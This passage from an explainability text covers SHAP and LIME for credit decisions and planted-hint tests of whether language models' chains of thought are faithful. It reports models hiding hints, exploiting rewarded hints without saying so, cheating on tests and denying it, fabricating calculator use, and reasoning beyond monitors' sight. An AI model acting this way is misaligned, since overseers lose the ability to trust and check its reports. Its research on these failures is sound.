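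Under the lender's formula, for example, the average score for all applicants is 7.5 − 3 − 0.5 = 4, using the averages given earlier, and the refused applicant scored 3. If SHAP fills in each missing input independently of the others, it attributes 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 to income, −4 − (−3) = −1 to the missed payment and −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 to the postcode. These add up to −1, the applicant's score minus the average.

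Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values have three desirable properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when its contribution grows. But the proof does not establish that the numbers describe how the model reached its output. The second lender's program refused an applicant because of a flagged postcode and never counted the three missed payments. Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, either one alone is enough for a refusal, so whichever is added first accounts for the whole change in output. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each problem half the credit.

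Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation has to cover more than 500,000 groups for each input, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups.

### LIME

LIME, as described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides a case into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and makes altered copies by removing some parts at random. It then fits a linear formula that uses only a few of the parts to the black box's outputs for these copies, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The formula's weights are the explanation. They can expose serious faults. One classifier was 94% accurate at separating messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host",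 which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

### Two inputs that always agree

SHAP attributions depend on how missing inputs are filled in. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a very small model. In a loan version of the example, the model has two yes/no inputs, a flagged postcode and short employment. Half of all applicants have both and the other half have neither. The model outputs 1, a refusal, if the postcode is flagged and 0 otherwise, and it ignores employment. The case to explain is an applicant with both, written (1, 1).

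One option is to fill in missing inputs from correlated data, using only applicants who match the inputs already known. If employment is known to be short, the missing postcode must then be flagged. The other option is to fill them in independently, by drawing from all applicants. The model's average output is then:

| Known inputs | Filled in from correlated data | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
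| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Employment only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders in which the inputs can join, so each Shapley value is the average of what an input adds when it joins first and when it joins second. With correlated data:

- postcode = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25
- employment = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

With independent filling:

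- postcode = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- employment = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average, so checking the total cannot show which pair is right.

The independent version reflects how the model works, because changing the employment input would never change the output. Short employment still predicts the refusal as well as the postcode does, and the correlated version reflects this pattern in the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the correlated version and treated independent filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct method, since an explanation should show what happens when someone changes the model's inputs.

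Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two methods depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's factors by both methods, and replaced the top factors one by one with their averages. Following the independent ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. In a second experiment, the goal was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. The correlated ranking found more of the right genes, because it gave credit to informative genes that the model did not use because it used similar ones instead.

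A refused applicant wants to know about the lender's model, so independent filling is the better choice for a refusal letter. The correlated version could attribute the refusal to short employment, which a US lender is not allowed to cite if its system did not score it. However, the correlated version can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a permitted factor as a stand-in for a forbidden one. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, it gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not include, because the index was correlated with factors that the model did include.

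The problem with independent filling is that it can create combinations of inputs that don't occur in the data. To calculate the values above, SHAP has to run the model on one such case, an applicant with a flagged postcode and long employment. This is harmless for a model that copies one input, but a neural network may give odd outputs for such cases, as it may in deletion tests. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both options have serious problems, since correlated filling requires a further model of how the inputs are related.

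### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. They cared mainly about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. Nearly all of them thought the numbers were not comparable between methods.

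Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top factors that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared factor only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts it only if it has the same direction, and signed rank agreement counts it only if both position and direction match. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how the explanations order a chosen set of factors.

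They applied these measures to LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods, with these results:

- **Reoffending data:** For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- **News text:** Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Images:** LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

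Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient multiplied by input in 7%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), or that its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules such as a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% who chose arbitrarily or did not know how to choose combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people.

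Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods often compute different quantities, as the two versions of SHAP do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, which would spare practitioners from choosing between methods. However, two methods that miss the same thing could still agree on a false explanation.

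### Recent results in credit and medicine

SHAP can give different explanations when it is run repeatedly on the same model and the same case. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this instability across several datasets and types of model. For one confident refusal in a German credit dataset, the top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Each run drew a new random sample of 100 past cases to fill in missing inputs. Replacing the random sample with a summary of the data made the runs more consistent but could move the result away from the one SHAP gave with all the training data. A lender that reports the same reasons every time may therefore still be reporting inaccurate ones.

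Retraining also changes explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point. The models performed almost equally well, but only the strongest and weakest factors kept a stable place in SHAP's overall ranking. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines why SHAP can explain two models differently even when their predictions agree. This need not be a fault in SHAP, since a faithful explanation should give different reasons for the lender's formula and the analyst's short-employment formula, even though they agree on every applicant on file.

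Medical studies report very different amounts of agreement:

- For diabetes prediction, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one factor at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.11.
- For stages of hepatitis C, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five factors, according to *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*.
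- For heart failure, they agreed on all of the top three: a measure of how well the heart pumps, diabetes and age. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* calls these factors "indisputably the core predictors", which is too strong, because the two methods could share a mistake.
- For medical abstracts, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods. Even SHAP and LIME, the pair that agreed most, had an average overlap of only 0.31, where 1 means identical lists of words.

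A clinical guide, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), notes that many people consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. It warns that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, whose diagnosis or treatment is most likely to depend on a small change.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods do not contain the information needed to infer what would happen if an input changed, although people often use them for this. More computing power would make SHAP's runs agree, but it would not solve this problem.

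Imagine two lenders that score applicants only by income band, with equally many applicants in each band:

| Income band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's score | −2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Lender B's score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | −2 |

Both lenders' scores average 4, and both lenders give 6 to an applicant in band 3, so SHAP gives that applicant's income +2 in both cases. If the applicant concluded that a higher income would help, they would be right about lender A but badly wrong about lender B.

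The theorem assumes that the method is "complete" and "linear". A complete method's numbers add up to the difference between the output and a baseline average. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's number depends only on that input's function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to join straight-line pieces in many ways, as ordinary neural networks are.

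Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution number, some possible model has both. Suppose a user applies a rule such as "a positive number means that more income helps". The rule has one guaranteed accuracy when more income does help and another when it does not. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the two add up to at most 100%, which random guessing also achieves.

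This is a worst-case result that might not hold for real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether to raise or lower an input, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

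The theorems do not rule out every approach. Attributions are reliable for linear models such as the lender's formula, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Someone with a specific question can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a small change in any of ten inputs affects the output, catching over 90% of cases with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input a separate number can fail even for very simple functions, and proposes giving one number to a whole group of inputs when they are correlated.

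A developer can also restrict the model so that scores never fall as income rises. If regulators required this, lender B's model would be illegal, and applicants would know without any attribution that a higher income could not lower their score.

### Whether to use a black box at all

Rudin's definition of an interpretable model includes restrictions of this kind. Rudin argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions partly because post hoc explanations contain errors, and partly because a developer can make them hide a model's use of a feature. Even without such manipulation, engineers have to check two models for faults, the black box and the one that explains it.

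Complexity causes practical mistakes too. The reoffending tool COMPAS uses so many factors that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also does not appear to consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Three short rules predict about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

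Rudin argues that a readable model can lead to better accuracy because it helps people notice and correct faults in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data.

Critics can reply that black boxes are sometimes more accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had a 0.917 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.900 for the best-known kind of readable model, a sum of one curve per input. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, describes the usual advantage of combined decision trees over simple regression as "material but not overwhelming". A lender with millions of customers might care about such a gap.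 But these comparisons use fixed datasets, so they do not test Rudin's claim that people can improve a readable model by working on the data.

Another difficulty is that an auditor or customer usually cannot replace a company's model with a readable one. Krishna and colleagues note that people often use post hoc methods without access to the underlying model. Ribeiro and colleagues also want a method that works on any model, so that buyers can compare several. Rudin sees the secrecy itself as the problem. The documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could interpret it if its owner published it, but a company can earn more from a secret model than from three public rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are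 on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, and regulators could see how much accuracy a lender gains from its black box.

The argument for using interpretable models instead of black boxes is weakest for large models that do many tasks. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accepts that an interpretable model may match a black box on a specific problem, but only if someone puts in the time and expertise to find it. Rudin thinks this is worthwhile when a flawed decision would cost more than an analyst's time, which is plausible for bail or credit decisions. But nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does.

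## Planted-hint tests of language models' stated reasoning

Many large language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought (CoT), reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. To test whether the account is accurate, researchers add a hint to a question, check that the hint changed the model's answer, and see whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

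### Why people treat the chain of thought as an explanation

A language model produces text in small pieces, computing each from all the text before it, so what it has already written can help with the next step. To multiply 37 by 24, it can write 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148 and then add them, which is easier than producing 888 at once. Developers train "reasoning models" to write out long passages of intermediate steps like these before they answer.

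The chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because it can be part of the process it describes. But the network also does a lot of computation for every piece of text, and none of it has to appear in the chain of thought.

Researchers often take a model's stated reasoning at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in fields where mistakes can do serious harm: 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

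People who oversee AI systems read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to do something wrong. They accept that this will miss some cases and warn that developers' design decisions could make the text less informative.

### How the test works

A planted-hint test has four steps:

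1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint as a reason.

Like the patch planted in pictures of dogs, the hint gives researchers one influence on the output that they know about in advance.

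Suppose a researcher tries this on 1,000 questions with four options each, always hinting at a wrong option that the model did not choose the first time:

| Answer with the hint | Questions | Chains of thought that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 720 | Not counted |
| The hinted option | 240 | 60 |
| One of the other two options | 40 | Not counted |

The simple score is 60 ÷ 240, or 25%. But a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so some of the 240 switches would have happened without the hint. The model switched to the other two options 40 times, which suggests about 20 chance switches per option. Subtracting 20 from 240 leaves about 220 switches that the hint caused, and a corrected score of 60 ÷ 220, or about 27%.

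This correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across all the options. The assumption is reasonable for wrong hints but not for right ones, because a model that retries a question is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

The 720 unchanged answers are harder to interpret. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many did not mention the cue in those cases either. The paper treats this omission as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too harsh if the cue had no effect, since a faithful explanation can leave out something that made no difference. An overseer might still want to know about the cue.

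As in the test by Mayne and colleagues, failure is stronger evidence than success, because stated reasoning that mentions the hint could still be wrong elsewhere.

### The first tests, in 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A), then asked a new question. The models chose (A) more often. Across the cues tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers in their chains of thought. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

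According to the online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result refutes the simple picture in which the question leads to the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone leads to the answer. The result does not show how much the chain of thought contributes to the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and then had the model answer. For example, a language model that applied the lender's formula might write "9 − 4 = 5, then 5 − 2 = 3, so refuse." A researcher could change the first result to 7, so that the next step would give 7 − 2 = 5, which is an approval. If the model still refused the loan, its answer did not depend on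 the written sum.

The models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on it less.

An answer that stays the same after these changes does not show that the original text was false. A capable model may have worked out an easy sum before writing it down, which would make the text unnecessary but correct. It may also correct a planted mistake without writing the correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a broader objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal workings.

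### Anthropic's test of reasoning models

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known planted-hint test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from two collections: MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has harder, graduate-level science questions. The hints took six forms:

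| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Opinion | A user or a professor suggests an answer |
| Consistency | An earlier reply in the conversation already gives the answer |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in worked examples, and the hinted option in the real question |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question include an answer key |
| Grading code | A short program accepts only the hinted answer |
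| Unauthorised access | A message gives the answer and describes it as improperly obtained |

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 open-weight models, cites these figures as the earlier benchmark. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

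Both reasoning models still did better than their makers' non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The paper on faithfulness and verbosity found the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in how much its chain of thought revealed on the cue about unethically obtained information.

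Chen, Benton and colleagues also tested whether more training would make a Claude model mention hints more often. They rewarded the model for correct answers on hard problems, without rewarding or penalising anything in the chain of thought. The rate at which it mentioned hints initially rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, relative to the starting rates, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

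In a further experiment, researchers rewarded a model for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Rewarding a model for its answers can therefore make it depend on a hint without making it more likely to mention it.

### Comparing cited factors with influential ones

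*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) tests the influence of factors already present in a question instead of planting one artificial hint. It defines faithfulness by the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. A second language model rewrites the question with one concept changed, such as a person's sex or a medical symptom, and the researchers measure how much the tested model's answers shift. Because each question provides little data, they use a statistical model to combine the evidence across questions.

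Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model that reads applications and explains its decisions. A concept test might give these results:

| Factor | Change in the chance of refusal when the factor changes | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 points | 95% |
| Postcode | 25 points | 0% |
| Length of employment | 1 point | 70% |

The explanations omit the postcode, which affects the model's output, and cite employment, which has little effect on it. A planted-hint test checks only for omissions. The concept test detects both faults without adding an unusual sentence about a professor to the prompt.

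Matton and colleagues found that language models' explanations sometimes hid the influence of bias on their answers in a task about social bias. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which pieces of evidence had influenced the model's decision.

Like deletion tests, the method works poorly when any one of several factors would be enough to decide a case. The second lender's applicant had both a flagged postcode and three missed payments, so the test would make an explanation that truthfully cited the postcode look unfaithful.

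*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing the reasoning. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Loire?" and "Is the Loire longer than the Rhine?", with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be faulty, and the model may have preferred "yes" before it wrote either. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but still not entirely faithful.

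### Whether an omitted hint matters

Some researchers think these tests make chains of thought look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. No readable text can list everything that affected an answer, and a chain of thought that omits a professor's opinion may still describe real steps. This is a fair objection to the label "unfaithful", but in a planted-hint test the omitted hint changed the answer, as the postcode can in the loan example.

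OpenAI researchers argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. They focus instead on monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. An observer can sometimes do this even when the model's account of its reasoning is inaccurate.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR observed that Anthropic's hints were very easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is (A)" without writing anything, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. METR expected models to write more about clues they had to work out.

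The researchers collected maths problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model solved one of these after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder clues was an email giving the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. They then measured how confidently each model could work out each clue without a chain of thought.

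METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Models often failed the strict test, even with complex clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed the relaxed test too.

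METR also gave another model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. This detector recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial.

These results show that chains of thought are informative, but not that they are true. METR illustrates the relaxed definition with an invented chain of thought about the clue "7 + 8 * 2". The text attributes the numbers to a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 to get 23. It meets the definition because it includes the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. An overseer would notice that something was wrong, but a loan applicant given an explanation like this would still have a false reason.

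The experiment also needed an unnatural prompt, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt could have made the models mention clues unusually often.

### The hint test on thirty newer models

By 2025 Anthropic had begun to doubt that planted hints still worked as a test. It wrote in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, that recent Claude models used hints much less, in some settings "essentially not at all". In a later card, Anthropic concluded that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness.

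*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from a 2026 project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. In an experiment designed mostly by humans, an automated research system tested the six hints on 30 models from several companies. Every model still followed some hints, though newer Claude models did so less often than those in the 2025 study. All the models followed wrong hints less often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the black-square hint to a wrong answer on 24% of the eligible questions.

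All 30 models were also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model that sees a correct hint may go on to solve the problem without relying on it. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the median gap shrank to 19 points, but every model still had a gap. A model can therefore give a sound argument for a right answer while leaving out what led it to choose that answer. In ISO/IEC terms, the user may mistake a justification for a rationale.

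A good score for one model is weak evidence that its successor will also score well. GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely acknowledged them. OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic release only summaries of the chain of thought. A summary could omit a hint that the full text mentioned, so scores based on summaries are not directly comparable with scores for models whose full chain of thought is available.

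The faithfulness score also depends on which model judges the chain of thought. The project could not reproduce the figures that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and R1 followed wrong hints far less often this time. R1 seemed much more faithful than in 2025 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but its score was close to the 2025 figure when the older Claude 3 Opus was. Nobody can tell which judge is right without correct labels to compare against.

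### Silence and false accounts

In one case on which the two judges disagreed, R1's chain of thought and visible response favored different answers, a difference that a single score can hide. The question concerned an 87-year-old woman who understood her condition and refused insulin, knowing that she would die without it. The planted grading code accepted only option (B), asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its chain of thought, R1 mentioned the code several times but kept returning to option (C), offering insulin and respecting her refusal, and ended on that option. R1 then chose (B) in its visible response, citing her age, her isolation and the hospital's possible liability without mentioning the code.

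Opus 4.8 labeled this faithful because the reasoning mentioned the code and the answer followed it. Claude 3 Opus labeled it unfaithful because the reasoning gave arguments against using the code. A doctor who read only the response would have seen neither the code nor the conclusion it replaced. Most of the reasons in the response had been rejected in the chain of thought.

Inventing a reason is worse than omitting one. Of the lender's two letters, the one about the missed payment omits the postcode, while the one about employment invents a reason. A planted-hint test counts both as a failure to mention the cue. To separate them, researchers would have to check whether the stated reasons had any influence, as Matton and colleagues do.

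The R1 case also shows why it matters whether people read the chain of thought or the answer. A model can acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer, and many users see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two on a larger scale, in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint.

Researchers can also look for false accounts by questioning models directly. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that omits a hint from its reasoning may have had no reason to mention it, but a model that is asked whether it cheated has a reason to mention the cheating.

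### What developers and the AI Security Institute reported in 2026

Recent reports from the laboratories mostly describe chains of thought becoming less revealing. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models' text. It also reports that the model's awareness of being tested or graded does not always appear in the text. Anthropic drew on evidence from inside the model as well as from the model's written output.

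In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's statement that the decrease appeared in its standard tests. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. A model can thus behave better even as its stated reasoning becomes less useful for detecting misbehavior.

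AISI drew similar conclusions from its own tests of several companies' models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

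AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any steps, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. The best earlier model solved problems rated at about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. METR's reassuring result concerned clues that a model could not use without writing. If models can now do more reasoning without writing it down, fewer clues are of that kind, and a test with METR's 2025 clues might give a worse result.

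AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although doing so over tens of thousands of words is still difficult for them. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. An exam question with an answer key attached obviously looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one may explain its reasoning more openly than it would to a customer. Concept tests may be less affected, because each altered question can still look ordinary.

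OpenAI expects the trend to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. OpenAI bases its conclusion on these two measures, though it calls both imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

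## Self-explanations compared with internal computation

When researchers plant a hint, they know one influence on the answer, but they still can't see the rest of the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, computed a sum internally, and compared this with the model's own explanation. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9 tens.

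The network had actually reached 95 along parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. Another used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people carry digits. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its parameters, and nothing in that process tied the method to the explanation. In ISO/IEC terms, the reply is a justification, since carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95, but it is not a rationale.

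The explanation came after a one-word answer, so unlike a chain of thought it could not have been part of the computation.

### How the tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind this result. It has four steps.

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers replace them with a second network that is easier to interpret. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is trained to reproduce the neurons' output using units called features, and is penalised for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on average for each piece of text. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, such as sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

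The researchers fit the replacement model to one prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where in the earlier text the model gets its information, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

**Draw an attribution graph.** This is a diagram of the active features, the words of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs, with arrows for their effects on each other. The strength of an arrow from s to t is

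activation of s × weight from s to t

The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In a drawing like this of the lender's formula, the arrow from one missed payment to the score would have a strength of 1 × −4 = −4, and the strengths of the three arrows into the score would add up to 3. A language model has many layers of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts and researchers group related features by hand.

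The graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. Researchers therefore suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

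Ameisen and colleagues also intervened while the model was adding 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. This result alone does not rule out carrying, because carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59. Better evidence against carrying is that disrupting the path for the last digit left the path for the approximate size mostly intact. A model that carried digits would need the sum of the ones to get the tens right.

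The match was imperfect. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

### Made-up working

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph indicated that it actually computed the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. In the first of these, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

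In the other cosine problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

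A planted-hint test can show that a suggestion changed an answer. Tracing also showed how the suggestion produced a false intermediate step. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and the resulting graph did not show why the model used the suggestion.

### Reports of weights that researchers installed

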